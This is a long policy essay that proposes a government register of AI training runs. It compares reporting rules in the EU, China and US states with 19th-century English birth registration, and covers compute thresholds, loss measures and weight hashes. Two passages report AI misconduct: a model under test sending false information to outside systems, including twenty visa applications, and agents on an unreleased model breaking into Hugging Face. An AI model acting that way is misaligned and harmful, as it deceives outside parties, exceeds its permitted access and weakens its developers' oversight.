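China bases its reporting duty on services offered to the public, with no compute threshold. Under rules on recommendation algorithms in force since March 2022, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of the algorithm within ten working days of launch. The provider files online with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, giving its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, and its own assessment of the algorithm.

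A register of training runs could borrow several steps that the rules require after filing. The regulator has thirty working days to register a complete filing, give it a number and publish it. The provider must then display the number on its website or app, report changes within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty if it ends the service. Users and rivals can therefore easily check whether a service has a number, which they cannot do in New York or the EU. The check depends on a public website or app, which a training run doesn't have, so a run's number would be visible only in documents that the developer or compute provider chose or had to show.

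China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, extended algorithm filing to generative services with the same potential influence and added a security assessment. In practice, a provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which examines the application and passes it to the national office. This path from local to central office somewhat resembles the English one, but the Chinese offices judge whether a service is acceptable, and English registrars had no such discretion over births.

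The Interim Measures do not apply to an organisation that develops generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company there could complete the example run and use the model internally without filing anything under the Measures. Like the American proposals for model registries, the Measures take effect when a model is released.

### The American duty that lapsed

The United States came much closer to a register of runs under the executive order of 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require continuing reports from companies that were developing the largest models or intended to. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report their ongoing and planned training, how they protected it, who owned and held the weights, and how the models performed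 in safety tests. The interim threshold for reporting was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre with a fast internal network. Another clause directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could be used for hacking.

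The developer would have had to report the example run because it used 3.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold for training runs. But if each of the 60,000 chips in Texas had a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations a second, their combined maximum would have been 6 × 10^19, which is below the threshold for large clusters, and nobody would have had to report the site as one.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a permanent reporting rule after a pilot survey earlier that year. American companies would have had to tell the bureau every quarter if they were "conducting any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or if they planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then have sent each company questions to answer within thirty days.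 It expected no more than fifteen companies to be above the thresholds.

Under the proposed timetable, a report on the third quarter was due on 15 October. If the developer had settled its plans by September for the example run to start in January, the bureau would have heard about the run almost three months before training began. The proposal did have a counterpart to that certificate, because a company that had reported an activity and then had none would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. If a known developer's letter was missing, the bureau would have had a reason to ask questions.

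President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, removing the instruction behind the quarterly reports before Commerce had finalised its proposed rule. The proposal had met objections about trade secrets and paperwork, but the revocation was part of a general reversal of the previous administration's policies. The episode therefore offers little evidence about whether a duty to report training runs would have worked, though it does show that the government could write one with a clear event, a threshold and a timetable for a small group of companies.

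### Federal policy at the end of 2026

Federal policy has since moved back towards oversight, though mostly by agreement. On 29 September 2026 AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may learn a good deal about a company's training, but hiring them does not amount to reporting a training run to the government.

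On 9 October the Trump administration announced that all AI companies must disclose safety incidents to federal agencies without delay and repair the damage, according to *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) from the news aggregator AiSeek. A White House task force on superintelligence oversees the requirement. The announcement followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had sent false information to outside systems, including twenty visa applications to the State Department, none of which went forward for review.

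As described, this duty is broader than the states' duties. The visa applications injured nobody, so they would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in New York or Illinois unless the model had also deceived its developer in a dangerous way. The duty is also much less definite, because AiSeek reports that the administration has not specified the enforcement process or the penalties, and "without delay" is harder to apply than 72 hours. AiSeek is an aggregator, so its account is weaker evidence than the text of a statute, and the later agreements on auditors suggest that the White House still relies heavily on cooperation. Either way, only an incident triggers a report, so a run that goes smoothly would not be reported.

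Proposals in Washington have not filled that gap. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over information on request, including training details and model weights, and could not deploy a model unless they complied. The government could obtain far more than a register entry holds, but the bill does not require routine notice at the start of each run. A framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would instead require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

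The table compares these regimes on each component of a register of training runs. The last column combines the 2023 order with the 2024 proposal, which never took effect.

| Part of a register | European Union | California | New York and Illinois | China | United States, 2023–25 (lapsed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report to government | Model, serious incident | Incident, internal risk | Company, incident, internal risk | Algorithm or public service | Training run, large cluster |
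| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | None | 10^26 for most runs |
| Notice of a run before it ends | Yes, through the notice of a model intended for the EU market | No | No | No | Yes, with plans up to six months ahead |
| Place of training | Not required in the notice | No | No | Not required by the rules on filing | Location of large clusters |
| Receiving office | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | New York: Department of Financial Services. Illinois: emergency management agency | Cyberspace Administration, with provincial offices | Commerce Department |
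| Official list | Models with systemic risk | None | Large developers that have filed | Filed algorithms, with numbers | No public list |
| Help in noticing a missing report | Commission can designate a model it discovers | None for runs | Published list shows missing companies, not missing runs | Service must display its filing number | Proposed confirmation of no activity for seven quarters |

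## Who must report, and what makes reporting compulsory

The AI laws of 2026 put the duty to report on the developer. The 1836 Act put it mainly on the registrar, who had to find out about births. Parents had to answer his questions but did not have to go to him, and the Act set no specific penalty for those who refused. In 1874 Parliament required parents to report births themselves. Registering deaths depended less on the family's cooperation, because anyone who buried a body without a registrar's certificate had to report the burial.

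### What the Act asked of parents

Section 18 required the registrar to find out about every birth. Under section 19, as Pratt prints it, a parent or the occupier of the house "may" give notice of a birth within forty-two days. Section 20 required the parents to supply the particulars within the same period, but only "upon being requested so to do". If they were dead, ill or absent, the occupier had to answer instead, and the keepers of prisons, workhouses and hospitals counted as occupiers. Section 19 was stricter about abandoned babies, whom parish overseers had to report at once, whether or not the registrar had asked.

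The penalties were similarly uneven. A registrar who failed to register a birth after due notice could be fined up to £50, and anyone who wilfully gave false particulars risked the penalties for perjury. But a parent who gave no particulars at all faced no stated penalty.

The Act made it harder to register a birth late. After forty-two days, the informant had to make a solemn declaration in front of the superintendent registrar and usually pay 7s 6d in fees. After six months the Act prohibited registration, and anyone who knowingly registered the birth risked a £50 fine. A family that had missed the first deadline therefore had some reason to leave the birth unregistered.

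### The prosecutions

Some parents refused to cooperate because they thought baptism was enough. John Wainwright of Sheffield gave that defence in October 1837, when he faced prosecution for refusing to sign the register, according to The Family Recorder's *Birth registration* (2011). Registrars could show other reluctant parents a handbill about his case. A few clergymen encouraged refusal. That same October, the Wolverhampton registrar complained that people in one parish would not register their children, often at the urging of the local clergyman, the Reverend Boyle. Collins describes the complaint in *Early civil registration*, a talk based partly on official correspondence.

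The case of Mary Shaw, a poor woman from Thurlaston in Leicestershire, led the government to state its legal argument. Annal (2019) recounts in *1874 Registration of Births* that the registrar, William Webb Warner, called on her on 1 September 1838 to register her child. She would not answer his questions, and when he asked for the child's name, she said she would have the child baptised at church as usual. On 3 January 1839 she appeared at the Leicestershire Quarter Sessions, a county criminal court, indicted for disobeying an Act of Parliament.

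The Registrar General told her in a letter that disobeying the Act was a crime even though the Act named no penalty. Where a statute ordered something without naming a punishment, he wrote, "an indictment will lie for disobeying the injunction of the Legislature".

Annal does not give the verdict, so the case is better evidence that the General Register Office would try this argument than that a court would accept it. The argument also could not be used against a parent whom no registrar had approached, because Shaw's offence was refusing to answer Warner's questions. Prosecution was slow as well. In 1874 the MP Lyon Playfair accepted that the courts could punish neglect of a statutory duty in this way, but called indictment a "cumbrous and expensive plan" (Hansard).

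### Was registration compulsory before 1875?

Annal and Collins, who researched the question together, call it a myth that registration became compulsory only when the 1874 Act took effect in 1875, though the claim often appears in guides to family history. They cite the prosecutions and the Registrar General's letter. Annal adds that the number of registered births fell slightly in 1875, when a new legal duty should have raised it.

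The politicians who changed the law did not think the 1836 Act had made registration compulsory. The Earl of Morley, who took an earlier version of the bill through the Lords in 1873, argued that registration could not be compulsory when the Act set no penalty for failing to register (Hansard). George Sclater-Booth, the minister in charge of the 1874 bill, told the Commons that registration of births was not compulsory in England and that the 1836 Act had not been intended to make it so.

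Much of the disagreement comes from treating two duties as one. From 1837 parents had to answer a registrar who asked about a birth, and some who refused ended up in court. They did not have to report a birth unasked until 1875. Annal and Collins are right about the first duty and the ministers about the second. The 1875 figures do not settle much, because a small fall in births could have hidden an improvement in registration.

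The same wording in an AI statute would let a developer keep quiet about a training run until an official asked, and the official would first have to suspect that the run existed.

### What the 1874 Act changed

The *Births and Deaths Registration Act 1874* made it the duty of the father and mother to give the registrar the facts of a birth and sign the register within forty-two days. If they failed, the duty passed to the occupier of the house, anyone present at the birth and anyone who had charge of the child. For a death in a house the order was more elaborate:

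1. the nearest relatives who were at the death or had attended the last illness;
2. any other relative in the same sub-district;
3. anyone else present at the death, and the occupier of the house;
4. the other inmates of the house, and whoever arranged the burial.

Lord Redesdale worried in 1873 that so many informants would spread the responsibility too widely. The penalties partly met this objection. Parents who failed to report a birth, and the people first in line to report a death who failed to do so, could be fined up to forty shillings even if nobody had asked them to report. Those further down the list could be fined only if they refused to answer the registrar or ignored a written demand to attend.

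This result was uncertain until late in the bill's progress. The version Sclater-Booth brought to the Commons had lost its penalty for staying silent. Playfair objected that it assumed the registrar to be "omniscient", when nobody could discover every birth in a large district unaided. In July the Commons rejected his amendment to penalise silence about a death, after Sclater-Booth replied that death registration was in substance compulsory already (Hansard). The Act as passed nevertheless penalised silence about both births and deaths.

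Sclater-Booth was wary of fines because local officers had repeatedly punished the same objectors to vaccination and had made the vaccination laws hated. His bill also made registration easier. Parents had three months to register without charge, instead of six weeks, and could pay a small fee for the registrar to come to the house. Lord Walsingham recommended it to the Lords as a "mild and convenient form of compulsory registration" (Hansard), compared with Scotland, where relatives had to go to the registrar's office in person, however far away.

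Under the 1874 Act, registrars in England still had a duty to find out about every birth. A birth could therefore be registered through either the parents or the registrar, who could issue a written demand if the parents did not report it.

### The burial certificate and the uses of an entry

Deaths had been easier to register from the start. Once a death was on the register, the registrar gave a free certificate to the undertaker or whoever else had charge of the funeral, and that person handed it to the minister. The act let a minister bury a body without a certificate, provided he told the registrar within seven days. If he did not, he risked a fine of up to £10. The summary printed in the margin of Pratt's text is stricter than the section itself, and reads as though burial without a certificate was forbidden.

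Morley's explanation was that "burial must follow death". Even a family with no interest in the register needed a funeral within days, and the minister faced a penalty if he ignored a missing certificate. The registrar therefore heard of the death from either the family or the minister.

Officials suspected that people were burying babies who had lived for a short time as if they had been stillborn, which kept them out of both the birth and death registers. The 1874 Act therefore required a doctor's certificate, a signed declaration or a coroner's order before a burial ground could accept a stillborn child.

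A birth had no equivalent of the funeral, and the benefit of registering a birth came years later. Suppose the girl born in August 1837 was due a legacy at twenty-one. In August 1858 a certified copy of her entry would prove her age, which a baptism record might not. Collins argues that one of the register's original purposes was to let people prove legitimacy, or a right to inherit, that they already knew they had. The 1874 Act also let schools obtain a copy for a shilling to check whether a child was old enough to work or had to be in class.

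Other parents had reasons not to register births. Playfair estimated that there were 40,000 to 50,000 illegitimate births a year and thought there was a motive to hide every one. He also accused the Anti-Vaccination League of encouraging parents to conceal births, since an unregistered child was more likely to escape vaccination. Companies would likewise have a reason not to register training runs if officials used the register to choose which companies to inspect or restrict.

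A developer gains much less from an entry than the girl with the legacy did. Its contracts and computer logs already show that it owns the model, and a leaked entry could help rivals. A government could offer an incentive, perhaps by buying only registered models, but that would not influence a company that meant to use its model only internally. The supply of chips is the closest equivalent to a funeral, because no large run can happen without them.

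### Who could report a training run

A registrar could not rely on searching to find training runs. A registrar of births in a district of 5,000 people could hear of a birth from the neighbours. An official outside a data centre can see that the machines are busy but not whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions.

The developer is the obvious first informant because it knows the planned compute, the start date and all the sites. The federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 relied on developers for that reason, but the developer may also have the most to gain from not reporting.

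The compute provider knows less, but it is often a separate company with less at stake in the model. It knows who is paying, how many chips they have and for how long. Suppose that in the example run a different firm owns the chips at each site, and that each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. Over ninety days the Texas chips could perform at most 4.7 × 10^26 operations, the Ohio chips 2.3 × 10^26 and the Norwegian chips 0.8 × 10^26. The firms in Texas and Ohio could work out that their customer might pass a threshold of 10^26. The Norwegian firm could be sure that its own share would stay below the threshold, so it would see nothing to report.

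Provider reports also lose much of their value when the developer owns the chips, as Google does for its Gemini models, because the same company would then file both reports.

An ordered list on the 1874 pattern could combine all three. The developer would be liable if it failed to report without being asked, the provider would be next in line, and the registrar could send either of them a written demand. The secondary duty would not transfer well, because a cloud company would not know whether its customer had filed a report, unlike an aunt living in the house, who would usually know whether the parents had registered the baby. A provider whose duty began only when the developer defaulted could always plead ignorance. The law would have to either make the provider report regardless or establish some proof of registration that it could ask the developer for.

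### Proposals for compute providers to report

The idea of using providers this way comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to check their clients' identities and report suspicious dealings. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim applied it to cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Providers would verify customers who used more than a set amount of compute and tell the US government about the high-risk ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, develops the plan and argues that providers could do much of this with information they already collect, such as billing records and chip-hours, without reading a customer's data or code.

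The Commerce Department proposed a narrower version in January 2024, under the clause on foreign customers in President Biden's executive order. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report, within fifteen days, any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates and the main type of chip, which is most of what a register entry would need. But the rule would not have covered the example run, because its developer is Californian.

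California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered domestic customers too. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a very large model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut the work down.

The Commerce rule was still a proposal at the start of 2026. SB 53, which California passed the year after the veto, puts its reporting duties on developers, as do the New York and Illinois laws and the EU's AI Act. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign users reach over the internet. The bill would regulate who may use the chips, but would not require routine reports of training runs.

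### Compute only against a run identifier

A stronger rule would forbid providers from supplying a large amount of compute to any customer without a run identifier. The developer would get the identifier by filing a short notice, and would give it to every provider it used. Each provider would quote it when reporting the chips and hours supplied.

The main advantage is that developers would then need an entry, much as families needed a funeral. The registrar would also hear of the run before it started. The shared number would solve the Norwegian problem by letting the office add the three providers' reports together. If the developer had declared 0.9 × 10^26 operations to stay under the threshold, reports indicating about 3.1 × 10^26 would reveal the false declaration.

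The most serious objection is that the registration number could become a licence. English registrars could not prevent a birth by refusing to record it, but an office that was slow to issue numbers could delay a training run that costs millions of dollars a day. Issuing the number automatically once the form is complete would remove most of this risk, though a later government could add conditions.

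The rule would also be hard to apply in practice, because large customers often reserve chips for years and use them for many jobs. The provider may not know when one run ends and the next begins, or whether the chips are training anything, so the developer would have to attach the number to each job. A developer determined to avoid the rule could split its orders between accounts, use its own chips or rent abroad.

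A milder rule, modelled on the burial clause, looks like the better place to start. A provider could supply compute without an identifier but would have to tell the registrar within seven days or pay a fine. A clerical mistake would then not stop anyone's work, and the registrar would still learn which customer to ask. If providers ignored the duty, or customers routinely lacked identifiers, there would be a case for the outright ban.

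### Penalties and the cost of a run

California, New York and the EU do not currently penalise failure to register a training run as such, but their fines for breaking other AI duties show how large a penalty legislators have been willing to set. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Under New York's RAISE Act, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use this power against a provider that failed to notify it of a very large model.

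The example run takes 100,000 chips for about ninety days, or 216 million chip-hours. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $430 million, or $200,000 an hour. California's maximum fine equals the cost of five hours of the run, and New York's equals the cost of fifteen. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum would be €300 million, in the same range as the cost of the whole run.

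The size of the fine should depend mainly on what a developer gains by staying silent and how likely it is to be caught. The cost of the run is only a rough guide. Filling in a form costs a developer almost nothing, so a $1 million fine is probably enough to make a careless company take care, but it would not deter one that thought a few months of secrecy was worth $50 million. Even the forty-shilling fine was heavier in proportion, at about 5% of a year's pay for a labourer on 15 shillings a week, while $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer in California.

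A fine for each day a developer fails to report, or one tied to turnover as in the EU, would be harder to treat as a cost of doing business. Sclater-Booth's warning about repeated penalties applies less here, because he was thinking of people who objected to vaccination, whom he regarded as obsessed rather than intent on breaking the law. A developer that failed to report would probably be seeking a commercial advantage. The 1874 Act also made individuals liable to prison for giving a registrar false information, with a maximum of seven years' penal servitude on indictment. The fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on the company, so a register of training runs would need a further rule requiring a named officer to sign each report as informant and making that officer personally liable if it is false.

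## Which events to register, and how to identify a model

A birth happens on one day and produces one person, who stays the same person for life. The girl born on 10 August 1837 could use her entry twenty-one years later because she was still the child it described. Training a model takes longer and goes through several stages, and developers sometimes restart or abandon it. Afterwards, anyone with the weights can copy them, change them or use them to make other models. An officer who signs for a training run therefore needs to know when the run begins and ends, how large it must be before the duty applies, and which model the entry describes.

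### The stages of a run

Developers first pretrain most large models to predict the next word of a text. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as math problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Developers can repeat or mix these stages.

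Suppose the example run spends sixty days on pretraining, twenty-five on reinforcement learning and five on fine-tuning. On day sixty the developer has a model that can continue a piece of text, and on day eighty-five it has one that can solve hard problems. Engineers also save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. Saving one every six hours would produce 360 checkpoints over the run, and nearly all of them would work as models, so no single date stands out as the model's birth.

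If some chips fail, or the model's predictions suddenly get worse, engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there, perhaps with different settings. A developer may also abandon a run. If the California company abandoned the example run on day forty, it would already have used 1.4 × 10^26 operations and would still have working weights.

For registration, a training run could start with the first change to the weights and end when the developer either puts a version to use or stops work on it for good. Use inside the company should count, because otherwise a developer could keep a run open for years by calling every version unfinished. Going back to a checkpoint would continue the same run. Training that starts from finished weights would be a new run, even at the same company. The example run would therefore be one event with three stages, and the restart in the second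 month would not require a second report.

### Two ways to count the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the model or from the machines. To work from the model, it multiplies the number of parameters (the weights) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. The six comes from the arithmetic of each step. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more operations. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

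6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The developer chooses both numbers in advance, so it can do this calculation before training starts. But the formula covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model may write many attempts at a problem before any weights change. It also leaves out computation repeated after a failure and some extra arithmetic on long documents. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token. For those, the formula needs the number of active parameters, because using the total could make the answer several times too high.

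To work from the machines, the developer multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, their utilisation and the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of the maximum speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. The example run uses 100,000 chips, each with a maximum of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation for ninety days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

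100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 = 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If the chips work at a constant rate, pretraining accounts for 2.07 × 10^26 of these operations, reinforcement learning for 0.86 × 10^26 and fine-tuning for 0.17 × 10^26. For a model with one trillion active parameters and 34.5 trillion training tokens, the formula based on parameters would give only the pretraining figure and miss the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which make up the last third of the run.

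Counting by machines covers every stage and every restart, but it does not separate training from other work, such as answering customers' questions, which would inflate the total. The result also depends on a utilisation figure that only the developer can measure well. At 30% the example run would come to 2.3 × 10^26 operations, and at 50% to 3.9 × 10^26. A chip's maximum speed also varies with numerical precision, and many chips do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Neither method includes the small experiments that come before a large run, or the computing that another model used to write some of the training data.

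A register could ask for the parameter estimate at the start and the machine count at the end. Whichever method a developer uses, the total must include every stage of training. New York's law already requires this, and so does California's, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Without such a rule, the developer could report the example run's reinforcement learning as a separate job of 0.86 × 10^26 operations, just below California's threshold.

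### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

The American state laws apply above 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan's compute comparison includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post citing a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows exceptions, and that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have used more.

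Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run, according to a detailed Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If so, a register with that threshold could miss the models it was meant to cover.

The reason is that better algorithms and data let developers do more with the same compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate with a simple equation:

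C = k ln F + b

The number k measures how much extra training compute raises a model's capability when the training recipe stays the same, and b measures the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k from three families of Meta's Llama models is 0.168, and b rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

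Sixfold gains each year compound to a 216-fold gain over three years. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 4.6 × 10^23 three years from now, less than 0.5% of the threshold.

That calculation depends on the sixfold figure, which is very uncertain. The values of k for the three Llama families differ so much that the estimated gain ranges from none to fiftyfold a year. Over three years, the result could be anything from no change to a 125,000-fold fall.

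Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress in small experiments. Between 2019 and 2025, better data improved models as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and better model designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, together they equal about a 44-fold increase over six years, or a little under twofold a year. They tested only public methods and pretraining, and their largest runs were ten million times smaller than the legal threshold, so their figure probably understates what the leading companies have achieved. Even at their rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost sevenfold in three years.

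Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the recommendation easier to trust. But with progress at sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about fifteen months of progress.

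### Other ways to decide which runs count

California's law requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two points but less well on the third, and the alternatives have different weaknesses.

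If the threshold fell sixfold a year, it would go from 10^26 operations to 1.7 × 10^25, then 2.8 × 10^24, then 4.6 × 10^23. At the example run's speed and $2 a chip-hour, the smallest run on the register would cost $139 million at the start and about $640,000 after three years. The register would then include universities and small companies whose models were far behind the leaders. A register of frontier runs doesn't need to include them, though a law aimed at a fixed level of danger might. Officials who reset the threshold each year could also respond to evidence better than a formula based on such an uncertain rate.

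If the register used a spending threshold, a company's finance department would know from the budget whether a run qualified, and an auditor could check. But a threshold in dollars goes out of date even faster than one in operations, because chips get cheaper at the same time as algorithms improve. If the price of computing fell by 30% in a year, a $139 million run would cost $97 million and no longer meet a $100 million threshold, even though the model and the number of operations were the same. Companies that own their chips could also dispute how much of the purchase price belongs to each run.

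**The developer's size.** An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an amendment that added a revenue test of $100 million to spare smaller startups. The final law uses $500 million. Revenue is easy to check and does not depend on algorithms, but a laboratory funded by investors may have hardly any. Total computing power would be a better measure of size. Although the size of a single run has become a poor guide, Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and for producing training data. But a company's size does not show which of its many runs to register.

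**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what governments care about. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index based on the method of Ho and colleagues, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number for each model. A company cannot hide a model from such a test by training it efficiently. But the scores have margins of error. Epoch gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with a range from 142.6 to 147.3, so a company could dispute a legal threshold of 145. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a capability test could trigger registration at the end of a run but not at the start.

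**Perplexity** measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it a quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure and suggested that companies agree not to go below certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models better. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it remains useful after models can answer every question on a test.

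Kaplan answered with three objections. First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning. In the figures that 机器之心 reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 model had a worse loss of 0.902, but on Anthropic's version of the capability index, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A threshold between the two losses would have caught GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and missed o3. Second, Kaplan argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse without harming the final product, for example by changing how they finish pretraining. Third, a limit on loss would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

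The last objection matters less for a register, which does not limit anything, but the other two still apply. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), which supports such limits as one measure among several, gives an extreme example of gaming. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

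Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but they used different test data, so readers cannot tell from these figures which model is better. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily make a shared test set.

Even with a shared test, loss would track capability unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A threshold set just below GPT-4's loss could have missed most of the company's progress in that time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, but capability scores have not sped up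 to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

A combination of a compute threshold and a capability forecast would probably work best. Every developer would register any run it expected to use more than 10^25 operations, which would cost about $14 million at the rates above. The companies with the most computing power would also register any run they expected to produce a model about as capable as their best one, however little compute it used. Kaplan notes that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be, so these companies already have some basis for judging this. The weakest part of the scheme is that outsiders could not easily check the forecasts, though capability tests at the end of each run would show if a company kept guessing too low.

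### Why register runs as well as released models

A release is easier to define than a training run, and most of the published proposals apply only once a model is released. By then the company may already have a stronger one. The figures in 机器之心 include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. Anthropic was already using the November model internally, and it scored 186.3 on the capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. OpenAI also had an unreleased model, with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

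These models can cause harm before any customer uses them. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI agents running mostly on an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law.

Registering runs would also let officials check promises that depend on dates. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, 机器之心 reports. Amodei has also suggested waiting some days after a new internal model finishes training before using it for AI research. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has done either unless they know when a run started or finished, which a list of released models would not show.

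The main drawback of registering a run when it starts is that plans change. Some entries would describe runs that ended early or produced a model half the expected size. Registrars of births did not have this problem because they recorded births after they happened. But officials can correct an entry with a later one. If they waited for a release, they would never learn of models that developers abandoned during training, even though the weights would still exist.

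### Four entries and how to link them

The register needs an entry when a run starts and another when it is complete. It also needs a way to record when a model is made from another model, and perhaps when a developer destroys a model.

| Entry | Event | What links it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Start | First change to the weights | New run identifier |
| Completion | First use of a version, or the end of work on it | Same run identifier, plus a hash of the final weights |
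| Derivation | Further training, merging, or training on another model's outputs | New run identifier, plus the identifier and hash of each parent |
| Deletion | Developer destroys every copy it controls | Run identifier and hash of the deleted weights |

The run identifier refers to the computation, so it can exist before the model is finished. The weights need a separate identifier, which could be a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file of any size. In one common version the string is 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights. The registrar could therefore identify an 800-gigabyte model without holding a copy. An inspector who later found a file on a server could check its hash against the completion entries.

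A hash of the weights file makes a model easier to identify than a person, since nothing on an 1837 birth certificate tied it to a particular body. A match is strong evidence that a model is registered, but a hash that matches no entry could belong to an unregistered model or to a registered one in a slightly different form. A thief could change one weight to get a new hash, and honest users also alter the file when they store the weights less precisely to save memory. The rules would at least have to fix the file format, so that two people with the same weights got the same hash.

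The register needs a rule for how much change makes a derived model a new entry. Suppose a second company obtains the weights from the example run and spends 2 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning to improve the model's programming. The new model's total is 3.12 × 10^26 operations, of which the second company performed less than 1%. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original compute, which would be roughly 10^26 operations for the example run.

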